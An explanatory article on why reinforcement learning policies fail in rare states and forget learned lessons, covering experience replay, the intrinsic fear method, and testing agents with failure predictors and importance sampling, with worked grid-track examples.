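# Finding and keeping the states where a reinforcement learning policy fails

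## Why trained policies fail in rare states and forget old lessons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its policy, the rule it learns for choosing actions, can do very well on average and still fail in particular situations, and further training can bring back failures it had already overcome. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to solve both problems by searching for failures during training, storing them and training on them again. They have applied this method to game-playing programs, robots and language models.

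### States, rewards and the average

A car on a small grid track illustrates the basic terms. At each step, the car's *state* is the cell it occupies, its speed, and whether the road is dry or icy. The *policy*, π, is the rule that picks an *action* (speed up, hold speed or brake) in each state. After each action, the car enters a new state and receives a *reward*. The reward is +1 for crossing the finish line and −1 for hitting the barrier at the bend, and either event ends the *episode*. Every other step has a reward of 0. For a language model, the prompt is the first state, each word the model writes is an action, and a grader's score is the reward.

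The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward for finishing at step 20 is multiplied by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Each episode begins in a state drawn at random from a *start distribution*, and the goal of training is to maximise the expected return over that distribution. Tang and Berseth (2024) write this expected return as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*.

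Suppose that one start in 100,000 has ice on the road, and that the policy brakes too late for ice. Learning to brake earlier would raise the return in an icy episode from about −0.8 to about +0.8, but it would raise the average return by only 0.000016. Finishing every dry-road episode one step sooner would raise the average by about 0.008, some 500 times as much. Training to maximize the average return will therefore favor small improvements on dry roads. A training run of 300,000 episodes will also include only about three with ice.

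*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes a mismatch between what engineers want, which is safety from every start where safety is possible, and what the algorithm optimises. Its toy problem suggests that giving every start equal training time would not fix this, because hard starts need more. Each start leads into a corridor of states, where one action moves forward and the other ends the episode with a reward of −1, so a long corridor requires many right choices in a row. The algorithm uses sampled runs to estimate how to adjust the policy, and the estimate is noisier for longer corridors. If every corridor gets the same number of samples, the policy learns the longest one slowest.

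Testing can miss rare failures too. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) spent 300,000 episodes training a simulated humanoid to stand, after which it fell in about one episode in 110,000. They note that a tester who samples ordinary starts needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. On the grid track, a test of 100,000 random episodes would have a 37% chance of containing no ice.

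### How a network forgets

Suppose the car does meet enough ice early on to learn to brake for it. Whether it keeps the skill depends on how its learned values are stored. Many algorithms learn an *action value* Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. If a table holds a separate number for every state-action pair, updating an entry for a dry road doesn't change the entries for icy roads. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) note in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that such a learner never forgets what it has learned about its environment. Realistic tasks have far too many states for a table, so a neural network computes all the values from one shared set of weights.

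An update at one pair (s, a) then also moves the estimate at some other pair (s′, a′). Tang and Berseth derive the size of the side effect to first order:

ΔQ(s′, a′) ≈ η · [∇Q(s′, a′) · ∇Q(s, a)] · δ(s, a)

Here η is the step size, δ is the prediction error that the update corrects, and the bracket measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights. The bracket is zero for two different entries in a table, but it is probably large for a dry bend and an icy bend, which differ in a single input. Thousands of dry runs in which holding speed is right will shift the icy values in the same direction, with no icy runs to correct them. Losing a learned ability because later updates no longer include the inputs that need it is usually called *catastrophic forgetting*.

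Tang and Berseth cite a measurement on Double DQN, a widely used value-learning algorithm, in which a single update had the side effect of changing the preferred action in about 10% of the states in memory. Most such changes presumably do little harm in states the policy keeps visiting, because it can correct them there.

*Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) describes several ways that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even on a single task: successive observations are similar, the changing policy alters which states come up, and the network's own estimates serve as its training targets. The changing policy matters most for failures, because a car that has learned to avoid a barrier stops producing the data about the barrier that sustained this behavior.

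Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, looked for this effect inside single video games. Their agent for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of linked rooms, stalled at a score of 6,600. They copied its network, started every episode of the copy where the original had stalled, and trained the copy only on what came after. The copy reached scores as high as 14,500. Across the Atari games, this procedure raised scores by a median of 25%, compared with 3.3% for training the original agent twice as long and 7.4% for doubling the size of its network. Too little training or too small a network therefore explains little of the improvement. However, the copy never has to play the opening of the game, so the experiment does not by itself produce one policy that plays the whole game better.

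Sharing weights does not always hurt. In *Pong*, Fedus and colleagues found that training on one stretch of the game mostly reduced prediction errors in the others, whereas in *Montezuma's Revenge* it raised them everywhere else. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how forgetting depends on task similarity as an open problem. Forgetting also occurs outside Atari games. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues observed it in pre-trained agents in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies it in language models.

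### Replay, and what a buffer throws away

The standard remedy is *experience replay*. The learner saves each *transition* (the state, action, reward and next state) in a *replay buffer* and updates the network on random draws from it. This breaks up long runs of near-identical data and lets one rare event serve several updates. It suits *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from data produced by earlier policies. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) reports that nearly all of these algorithms still manage the buffer as the original DQN algorithm for Atari games did, keeping the last million transitions, discarding the oldest first and sampling uniformly.

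On the grid track, a replay buffer of a million transitions holds 50,000 episodes of 20 steps. Ice turns up once in 100,000 episodes, so about 60% of the time the buffer holds no icy run at all. An icy run that does enter the buffer gets little use. In the Atari setup that *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) started from, the learner revisits each transition eight times on average before it drops out. Lipton and colleagues explain that once the disastrous runs have left the buffer, the updated network no longer discourages a return to those states. They added a separate buffer of danger states. An unlimited buffer with uniform sampling would not be enough, because the icy runs would become a vanishing share of the draws.

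Schaul and colleagues changed the draws. Their *prioritised replay* favours transitions that the network predicts badly. The measure is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value predicted for an action and the value implied by what followed:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

In this formula s′ is the state that came next, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Transition i gets priority pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where ε is a small constant that keeps every transition in play, and the sampling probability is

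P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The exponent α sets how strongly priority affects sampling, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. At α = 0.6, one of the values used in "Prioritized Experience Replay", a transition with 100 times the priority of another is sampled about 16 times as often. Because this skews the data, a correction shrinks the updates from over-sampled transitions. DQN with prioritised replay beat uniform DQN on 41 of 49 Atari games, with a median score of 106% of the human level, compared with 48% for uniform DQN.

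That is a large gain in learning speed and average score, but the method does little to keep old failures in training. The buffer is still a sliding window, so an icy run is eventually deleted however high its priority. The learner updates a transition's error only when it replays that transition, so one with a low error at first may never be replayed again, even if the network has since forgotten it. Prediction error also doesn't measure failure. If the network already predicts a crash on ice, the crash produces almost no error, even where earlier braking would have prevented it.

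Other designs change what the buffer discards. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) adds a long-term memory to the buffer of recent experience and fills it using a ranking rule, such as spreading the stored examples over the state space. *ARROW* (2026) splits its memory equally between the latest 262,000 or so observations and a random sample of the whole history.

One argument against keeping old data is that much of it comes from worse policies. On simulated humanoid tasks, *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) found that a buffer of the latest 300,000 transitions did 4.6% better than one of a million, measured by the area under the learning curve. A mild preference for recent data within the larger buffer gained 12.9%. But these are averages, which can hide failures in rare conditions such as ice.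 *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two cases: discarding old data helps most after the environment has changed for good, and a broad history helps when earlier conditions can return. Rare failures fall into the second case because the conditions that cause them can return.

### Which failures are worth keeping

Not every bad outcome is a lesson. A car that starts on ice at full speed, one cell before the barrier, will crash whatever it does. *Regret* separates this case from a real mistake. It is the best return that any policy could achieve from a state, minus the return that the current policy gets:

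Regret(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

For the car that brakes too late, regret is about 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6. For the doomed car, both terms are the same, so regret is zero. Ranking starts by low return alone would put the doomed car at the top. In an example of this problem from So and colleagues, an adversary that may choose the worst start for the policy picks an extreme snowstorm at high speed. Every policy scores equally badly there, so training has no direction in which to improve, and the policy gets no practice on starts it could have learned to handle.

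Nobody knows V* in a realistic task, so practical methods estimate it. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes one common substitute, the highest return seen so far in the same setting. For language models, *Frontier Learning* (2026) estimates regret from n attempts at a problem, s of which succeed. Regret is 1 − s/n if at least one attempt succeeds, and zero otherwise. Two successes in eight attempts give 0.75, and eight successes give zero. No successes also give zero, which is right for an impossible problem but wrong for a solvable one that the model has not yet solved, so estimates like this can miss the hardest useful failures. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports a related problem with two standard estimates, which in practice favour settings that the policy already solves most of the time.

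In an environment without randomness, as So and colleagues point out, one safe run proves that a starting state is survivable, but a crash may only mean that the policy is poor.

### Four things to store

Once a failure has turned up, the choice of what to store decides what training can do with it later.

A stored transition records that the car held its speed on ice and hit the barrier. The network can learn from it that this action was bad in this state, but the transition doesn't show what the current policy would do there, because an older policy chose the action. In the Atari experiments of Schaul and colleagues, that older policy was often hundreds of thousands of updates out of date.

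If the state itself is stored (this cell, this speed, ice), training can *restart* the car from it and let the current policy drive. Repeated attempts then show whether the policy still fails there. Fedus and colleagues trained their copied agent this way. The method needs a simulator that can load a saved state, or someone willing to set up the physical scene again. It also shifts training away from the task's *ordinary starts*, from which the policy must eventually perform.

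A *level* is one whole configuration of an environment. Its parameters, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze, control the initial state, the transitions and the rewards, according to *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023). Replaying a level starts the episode from the beginning, so the policy has to reach the difficult state on its own and may take a route that avoids it. A stored prompt does the same job for a language model. During training, So and colleagues kept a "rehearsal" store of starting conditions that seemed survivable but that the current policy handled badly. When they removed it, training became unstable and the policy forgot how to handle more of the easy starts in a simulated driving task.

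In games, a policy may fail because of what its opponent does, and in that case the opponent should be stored. A saved opponent responds to the policy's new moves, so a rematch can reach positions that neither side has met before. Schaul and colleagues mention a precedent from 1997, a "hall of fame" of past opponents, as a way to prevent cycles in which a policy learns to beat the newest opponent, forgets how to beat an older one, and has to learn it again.

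Every method that follows this approach can be described by how it finds failures, how it keeps them, and what effect keeping them has. To find failures, a method may use an *oracle*, a procedure outside the policy that can determine whether the policy fails in a given state; a *failure detector*, a model trained to predict failure; an estimate of regret; or an *adversary* that searches for inputs or moves that make the policy fail. Methods also differ in which of the four forms they keep failures in, how long they keep them, and how often training returns to them. Measuring the effect of keeping failures requires two separate measurements. *Retention* is the share of once-handled states or prompts that the policy still handles later. *Robustness* is how well the policy holds up against failures it has not been shown, including those that a new search finds. Practice on a stored icy bend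 could give the car full retention there without making it any safer on gravel.

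## A buffer of danger states that is never emptied

In 2016 Lipton and colleagues published *intrinsic fear*, an early method for keeping failures in training, and they revised it in 2018. The method stores the states that came just before past disasters, trains a second network to recognise them, and penalises the policy for approaching similar states. It targets a fault in the deep Q-network (DQN), the Atari-playing algorithm whose policy picks the action with the highest estimated value.

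### A mistake that keeps coming back

As with the car on ice, once the policy avoids disasters, examples of them drop out of the replay buffer, and the policy can start causing them again. Lipton and colleagues named this cycle the Sisyphean curse, after the king in Greek myth who has to push the same boulder uphill forever.

They built a toy task, *Adventure Seeker*, to show it in a simple setting. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is a single number s, the player's position between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to s. If the player goes past either end, they fall and the episode ends.

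A good policy only needs to go right below some threshold position and left above it. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but with further training it kept switching between that policy and one that moved right from every position and so walked off the edge. The number of falls per turn settled at a constant rate that more training did not reduce. The layout of the task probably encourages this, because moving right is correct on most of the hill and the shared weights generalize that to the last few steps before the edge, where a cautious policy no longer collects data.

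Cart-Pole is a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives, and it fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the track. A DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, and its failure rate again levelled off above zero.

Some of the researchers' colleagues suspected that the problem arose instead because a DQN learns from data produced by older policies. Lipton and colleagues therefore also ran a variant of expected SARSA, which learns the values of the policy it is currently following, but the problem persisted on both tasks. *Trial without Error* (2017) supports the diagnosis with another algorithm. A trained *Pong* agent kept attempting a catastrophic move about once in 80 episodes, and it stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning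 and made it always take its most probable action.

### How the fear model works

Intrinsic fear needs a *catastrophe detector*, a function that returns 1 if the current state is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. This is a weak oracle because it detects a fall only after the player has fallen, so the agent has to learn for itself which states come before a fall.

The algorithm learns from two buffers of states. When a catastrophe occurs at turn n of an episode, it copies the k states before the catastrophe into a danger buffer and the earlier n − k states into a safe buffer, where k is called the *fear radius*. For example, if k is 20 and a catastrophe occurs at turn 100, the last 20 states before it count as dangerous and the first 80 as safe. If the episode was shorter than k turns, all of its states count as dangerous. The algorithm adds to both buffers throughout training and never deletes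 from them.

A second network, the *fear model* F, takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. After every turn, the algorithm updates it on a small batch drawn half from the danger buffer, labelled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labelled 0. The main defence against forgetting is that danger states make up half of every batch, even if they are a tiny share of everything the agent has seen.

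Lipton and colleagues describe F's output as the probability of a catastrophe within k steps, but splitting each batch evenly between danger states and safe states inflates it. Suppose that 1% of all stored states are danger states. A state with a 1% risk is then equally common in both halves of the batch, so a well-trained F outputs 0.5 for it. The output is better used to rank states by danger.

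The fear model affects the policy through the Q-learning target, the number towards which each update moves the estimate Q(s, a). For a transition with reward r and next state s′, the target becomes

y = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r − λ. (The paper's formula omits the discount factor γ, which normally multiplies the maximum in Q-learning.) Training was more stable when λ rose gradually from zero, over 1,000 moves in *Adventure Seeker* and a million steps in Cart-Pole.

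In *Adventure Seeker*, λ was 40 and the fear radius was 5. If F scores a position near the edge at 0.1, the target for stepping there drops by 4, which is more than the player could earn in four turns anywhere on the hill.

The danger buffer helps when the policy starts to drift towards danger, although the policy never trains on the buffer directly or restarts from a stored state to practise a rescue. If the network has forgotten the edge and the player starts walking right, the first steps into the danger zone already carry a penalty, so the estimates can recover before the player falls. A plain DQN gets no such signal until the fall, and then has to propagate it back one transition at a time.

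With fear, every model in *Adventure Seeker* stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of replaying failures more often than other experiences, and found no improvement over the plain DQN. They report this result in one sentence without giving the settings, so it is weak evidence against replaying failures in general. They also measured their own method indirectly, by counting catastrophes during training. They did not return to particular stored states to check whether the policy could still handle them.

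### Why a small fear radius fails

In the first Cart-Pole experiments, which used a shorter fear radius, some models went millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others did badly. In the ones that did badly, the fear model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the pole was already falling too fast to save.

The policy learns very little from a penalty in such a state, like that of the car that starts on ice one cell from the barrier. Fear has to begin early enough that one action leads towards safety and another towards danger. In the successful runs, F often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that this gradual rise gave the DQN a more useful signal. They settled on a radius of 20 for Cart-Pole, and report that on many problems the best radius was wider than prior knowledge would suggest.

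A wide radius also puts harmless states in the danger buffer. An untrained policy drops the pole after about 20 steps, so with a radius of 20, nearly every state from the earliest episodes counts as dangerous, including the starting states, where the pole is upright. Nothing ever removes these labels, and they lose influence only as longer episodes put similar states into the safe buffer. Phasing in λ slowly presumably helps, since the penalty is weakest when the labels are least accurate.

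### What the penalty can cost

Subtracting a penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it could make the agent too timid. The 2016 version of the paper proved that the best policy stays the best, but only if that policy never enters a danger state, the detector makes no mistakes and the fear model is perfect. The 2018 revision replaced this with a bound that allows some visits. Let ε be the share of steps that the best policy π* spends in danger states, and let π_F be the best policy once the penalty is included. Then

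η(π*) − η(π_F) ≤ λ · ε

where η is the average reward per step, without penalties. The argument is short. F is at most 1 and is zero outside the danger zone, so the penalties cost π* no more than λε per step. With penalties counted, π_F does at least as well as π*, and taking the penalties away again can only raise its score.

With λ = 0.5 and a best policy that spends 2% of its steps in danger, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. With λ = 40, as in *Adventure Seeker*, even 1% of steps in danger allows a loss of 0.4 per step, in a game where no step earns more than 1. The guarantee is therefore strong only when a good policy rarely comes close to catastrophe. It also covers only the reward lost to the fear penalty, and doesn't show that a DQN with a fear model will reach π_F or stop having catastrophes.

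The second theorem deals with a fear model learned from N examples, which will make mistakes. The loss from these mistakes shrinks in proportion to 1/N and grows with λ and with the fear model's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a classifier is. Mistakes also add up over the steps that the agent looks ahead, which number roughly 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with an unreliable fear model may do better with a smaller discount factor γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95, for example, shortens the horizon from about 100 steps to 20.

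The fear model learns from states that earlier policies visited, and an appendix adds a term to the bound that grows with the difference between those states and the ones the new policy visits. A policy drifting back towards an old mistake is changing which states it visits, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest in the situation intrinsic fear was designed for. The permanent danger buffer may make up for this in practice, since it still holds examples from the last time the policy visited those states, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

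### Three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues then tested the method on *Seaquest*, *Asteroids* and *Freeway*, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. They labelled every lost life as a catastrophe. The version with fear earned more reward than the plain DQN in all three games. The paper shows the scores as learning curves, without a table of final values. These curves are weaker evidence for the claim about forgetting than the results on the toy tasks.

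The gap is clearest in *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. Over a few thousand episodes, the plain DQN scored zero, while the version with fear improved rapidly. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the plain DQN's failure, because it had never crossed the road in the first place. More likely, the penalty gave the other agent something to learn from before its first crossing, when the game itself gives no feedback.

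In *Seaquest*, where a diver shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen, the agent with fear scored much higher than the plain DQN but lost lives at about the same rate. It had fewer catastrophes early in training, then shifted to a style of play that earned more points but led to more catastrophes. The improvement was larger in *Asteroids*, where the player shoots rocks and loses a life by colliding with one.

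The *Seaquest* result conflicts with the method's assumption that the best policy never comes near a catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable for a car that must not hit a pedestrian, but doubtful for a game with three lives, where a high-scoring player may sensibly risk one. If the best policy spends much of its time close to disaster, ε is large and the first theorem guarantees little. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that earns praise for a closer shave. The best shave lies just short of a cut, so a wide fear radius would penalise good shaves as well as bad ones. *Adventure Seeker* has a mild form of the same conflict, since the highest ground is next to the edge.

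The method also depends on catastrophes being preceded by recognizable states. A car can't hit a pedestrian in the next second if nobody is nearby, so the states before a collision look different from ordinary driving. If a single action could cause disaster from any state, there would be no danger zone to learn, and the researchers say their method might fail. The method also needs a detector to label catastrophes. Falls and lost lives are easy to label automatically, but many harms are not, and a catastrophe the detector misses never enters the danger buffer.

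### Fear from examples and from prediction

Intrinsic fear starts with an empty danger buffer, so the agent has to experience catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to supply the examples in advance. They recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches a fatal spot within three actions, and 38 in which it moves anywhere else. A memory module, a network that compares new inputs with stored ones, learned to tell the two kinds apart. During the agent's training, the module compared the agent's latest three views with its memory, and the agent received a negative reward when they were similar enough to the dangerous sequences to pass a threshold.

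The test was Sidewalk, a simulated 3D task in which the agent must walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode but carries no penalty. Episodes last at most 150 steps. The agent trained with PPO, an algorithm that improves the policy directly, and each setting had five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Average steps per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
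| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, the agents lasted somewhat longer than agents without fear. With the highest threshold they did not, because only a very close match to the stored sequences triggered the penalty. None of them learned the task to any useful degree. In most long episodes, the agent stayed out of the street without reaching the goal. An earlier method guided by an optimal policy averaged a reward of 0.77.

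The single-image version, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, failed because its penalty was almost always on, at about 0.5 per step. The agent did best by ending the episode quickly, so it walked into the street sooner than an agent with no fear penalty. Intrinsic fear gives some protection against this because it penalizes the crash itself by λ. But if the fear model output 0.5 everywhere, two more steps would still bring the same total penalty as one crash.

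Sanchez and colleagues show that a few dozen examples can produce some avoidance before the agent has encountered the danger. They did not measure forgetting, so their experiment doesn't show whether the avoidance would last through the kind of long training that made the DQN fail in *Adventure Seeker*.

Researchers were still subtracting a fear term from the learning target in 2026. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, compute it with a *world model*, a set of networks that predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. Their fear signal is

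F = β · ĉ + (1 − β) · σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted chance of a violation, σ̂ is the model's uncertainty about its own prediction, and β sets the balance between them. Because uncertainty counts as fear, the car can be wary of a situation that resembles no past crash, which a danger buffer cannot achieve by itself. When fear passes a threshold, an expert controller takes over, and the policy later trains on a recording of what the expert did. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving and in tests with a mobile robot, though the expert's help makes it hard to credit the penalty alone.

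The change also gives up the fixed share of training reserved for dangerous states. The world model trains on the ordinary replay buffer of real driving, so its predictions of danger could get worse as the policy improves and violations become rare. Lipton and colleagues made the same point about their own method in 2016, that a fear model protects the policy only as long as the fear model doesn't forget.

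## Predicting failures from the records of weaker agents

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built a *failure probability predictor* for testing agents after training. It scores a starting state before the episode begins, whereas the fear model scores each state as the agent reaches it. A tester can therefore run the agent only from the starting states with the highest predicted risk of failure. The predictor learns from records of the agent's training, when earlier, weaker versions failed far more often than the finished agent does.

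### The cost of random testing

The usual test runs an agent from ordinary starts and counts its failures. If the agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance that N episodes show no failure at all is (1 − p)ᴺ. For the simulated humanoid that falls about once in 110,000 episodes, the chance that 300,000 test episodes show no fall is

(1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.065

Such a test is longer than the agent's whole training and would still miss the problem about one time in 15. A test a tenth as long would miss it 76% of the time. Even 300,000 episodes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

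Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that thinks one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving. The company should then release the car only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence through ordinary driving would require about 300 million test miles without an accident.

Older methods for studying rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, repeatedly sample cases, keep those that came closest to failing, and sample more like them. They need a score for how close each case came to failing. The humanoid's test records only whether it fell, so nearly every case has the same result.

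### Weaker agents as training data

The researchers instead used data from earlier in training, when failures were common. For each training episode, they took the start x, a description θ of the agent at that time, and the outcome. The description included how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the algorithm added to the agent's actions to make it explore. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from x and θ. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

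They call this a *continuation approach*, and they explain it with a simplified case in which the risk splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g measures how hard the start is, and h measures how prone the agent is to failure. Suppose h is 100 times larger for an early version than for the finished agent. In the same number of episodes, the early version will produce 100 times as many failures, spread over the starts in the same proportions. If learning g takes a fixed number of failures, the network needs only a hundredth as many episodes to learn it from the early version.

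The network will probably get h wrong for the finished agent, because that agent fails too rarely to give the network much to learn from. This error does no harm here, because doubling h doubles the predicted risk of every start and leaves their order unchanged.

If an early version of the car on the grid track crashes in 20% of icy starts and 2% of gravel starts, and the finished car crashes in 0.2% and 0.02%, the two factors separate perfectly. Icy starts are ten times as risky as gravel starts for both versions, so the early records are a good guide to where the finished car will fail. If later training cures the crashes on ice but not those on gravel, predictions from the early records will favor the wrong starts. With θ as an input, the network can learn this change, but only if the later versions crashed on gravel often enough to show it.

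### Searching for a failure

With a perfect predictor, the fastest search would run the agent from the single most dangerous start until it failed. A learned predictor makes mistakes, and a search for its highest output may simply find one of them. Uesato and colleagues therefore used a looser rule:

1. Draw n ordinary starts at random.
2. Run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.
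3. If the agent succeeds, draw n new starts and repeat.

The search is a simple adversary. Unlike a trained opponent, it can't create situations of its own, so every failure it finds could also occur in ordinary use.

They tested the rule on two tasks, with five agents each. In the driving task, a start is the shape of a racetrack, given by 12 numbers, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, a start is a standing pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The poses came from successful runs by another trained agent, which is good evidence that a capable policy could stay up from each of them. The value of n was 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.

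| Median episodes to find a failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Search with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The humanoid agent falls in about 1 in 110,000 random starts, so the chances of a fall across 10,000 starts add up to about 0.09. The riskiest start in such a sample therefore has, on average, at most a 9% chance of a fall, and even a perfect predictor would need about 11 episodes to find a fall. The actual predictor needed a median of 33. Sampling 100,000 starts cut the median to 11, and sampling 1,000 raised it to 173.

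### Estimating the failure rate

One failure doesn't tell a tester how often the agent fails, and the failure rate among hand-picked dangerous starts is far too high. *Importance sampling* corrects for the picking. The tester draws starts from a skewed distribution q instead of the ordinary distribution p, and gives less weight to failures from starts that q favours. After T episodes, the estimated failure rate is

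P̂ = (1/T) Σₜ Cₜ · p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)

where Cₜ is 1 if episode t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the true rate for any q that leaves out no start from which the agent can fail. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise choice uses the square root of the risk:

q(x) ∝ √f(x) · p(x)

To sample from q, the tester draws an ordinary start and keeps it with probability √f(x).

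Suppose that one start in 1,000 on the grid track is icy, and that the car crashes in a quarter of icy episodes and in one dry episode in a million. Each kind of start is tested in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its crash rate. This is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 for ice and about 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 for dry road, so a third of the tests take place on ice. That is 333 times the ordinary share, so each icy crash counts as 0.003 of a crash. In 1,200 tests, about 400 are icy and 100 of those end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.003 / 1,200 = 0.00025. The true rate is 0.000251. Random testing would need about 140,000 episodes to be equally precise.

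Without the square root, 99.6% of the tests would be on ice. A crash on a dry road would then be very rare and would count as about 250 crashes, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from random testing.

The goal in the experiments was to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. For driving, this took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every kind of failure the agent has.

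### Re-running stored failures

A simpler way to use the training record is to store every start from which the agent failed during training and run the finished agent from each of them again. Uesato and colleagues included this method in their comparison of search methods. They began with failures from the runs with the least exploration noise and took the most recent first.

For the humanoid, finding a fall took a median of about 10,000 episodes, one-eleventh as many as random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor. For one of the five agents, no stored start led to a fall, so the researchers had to go back to random testing. In the worst case, the method took 220,000 episodes, more than random testing needed for any of the agents. In the driving task, the agents had trained on sharper bends than those in the test, so fewer than 20 stored tracks could have appeared in the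 test, and none of them caused a crash.

The agent that passed every stored case could still fall, because it had learned to handle those poses without losing the underlying weakness. A tester who checked only the stored cases would have measured perfect retention and concluded that the agent was safe.

Later work found that the value of re-running failures varies with the agent. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) tested agents trained to park a car, walk as a humanoid and drive on a track. Re-running stored failures exposed 31 failures in parking, 1 in walking and 13 in driving, while 100 random tests exposed about 1 in each. For other agents trained in easier versions of the same environments, re-running their stored failures exposed only 1, 1 and 2. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, since the second parking and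 driving agents had only 17 and 13 stored failures to re-run.

They mainly proposed using stored failures as starting points for a search. Their tool, Indago, changes a stored case step by step to raise the predicted risk, for example by turning around the car that the agent has to park. Its most productive version found 27, 4 and 42 failures per 100 tests, compared with 13, 1 and 5 for the 2018 rule of ranking random starts. Many of these failures were similar. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made the search reward variety as well as risk, and found up to 40% more distinct kinds of failure in parking and up to 83% more in driving.

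Some of Indago's advantage may come from finding the same failures again. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search on the driving task and found that about 33 of the 37 failures in each run were exact copies of stored ones, so it counts only new failures. Its predictor also uses more of the training record. It learns to simulate whole episodes and estimates the risk of a start from how the simulated episodes end. In 50 tests it found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking (compared with 11.2 for the best earlier predictor), 21.5 for the humanoid (compared with 17.6) and 12.2 in driving (compared with 6.8).

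Xu and colleagues also measured how out of date a training record becomes. They ran each finished agent once from thousands of recorded starts and compared the results with the original outcomes.

| Task | Starts re-run | Failed before, passed now | Passed before, failed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

The finished agents succeeded from about 60% of the stored failures in parking and for the humanoid, and from nearly 40% in driving. They failed from under 1%, about 4% and about 6% of the starts that an earlier version had handled (last column). This may be forgetting or luck, since a single run can succeed or fail by chance. For the humanoid, almost as many starts changed from success to failure as from failure to success, as luck alone would produce. Measuring retention properly would take several runs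 from each start.

### Failures that weaker agents never had

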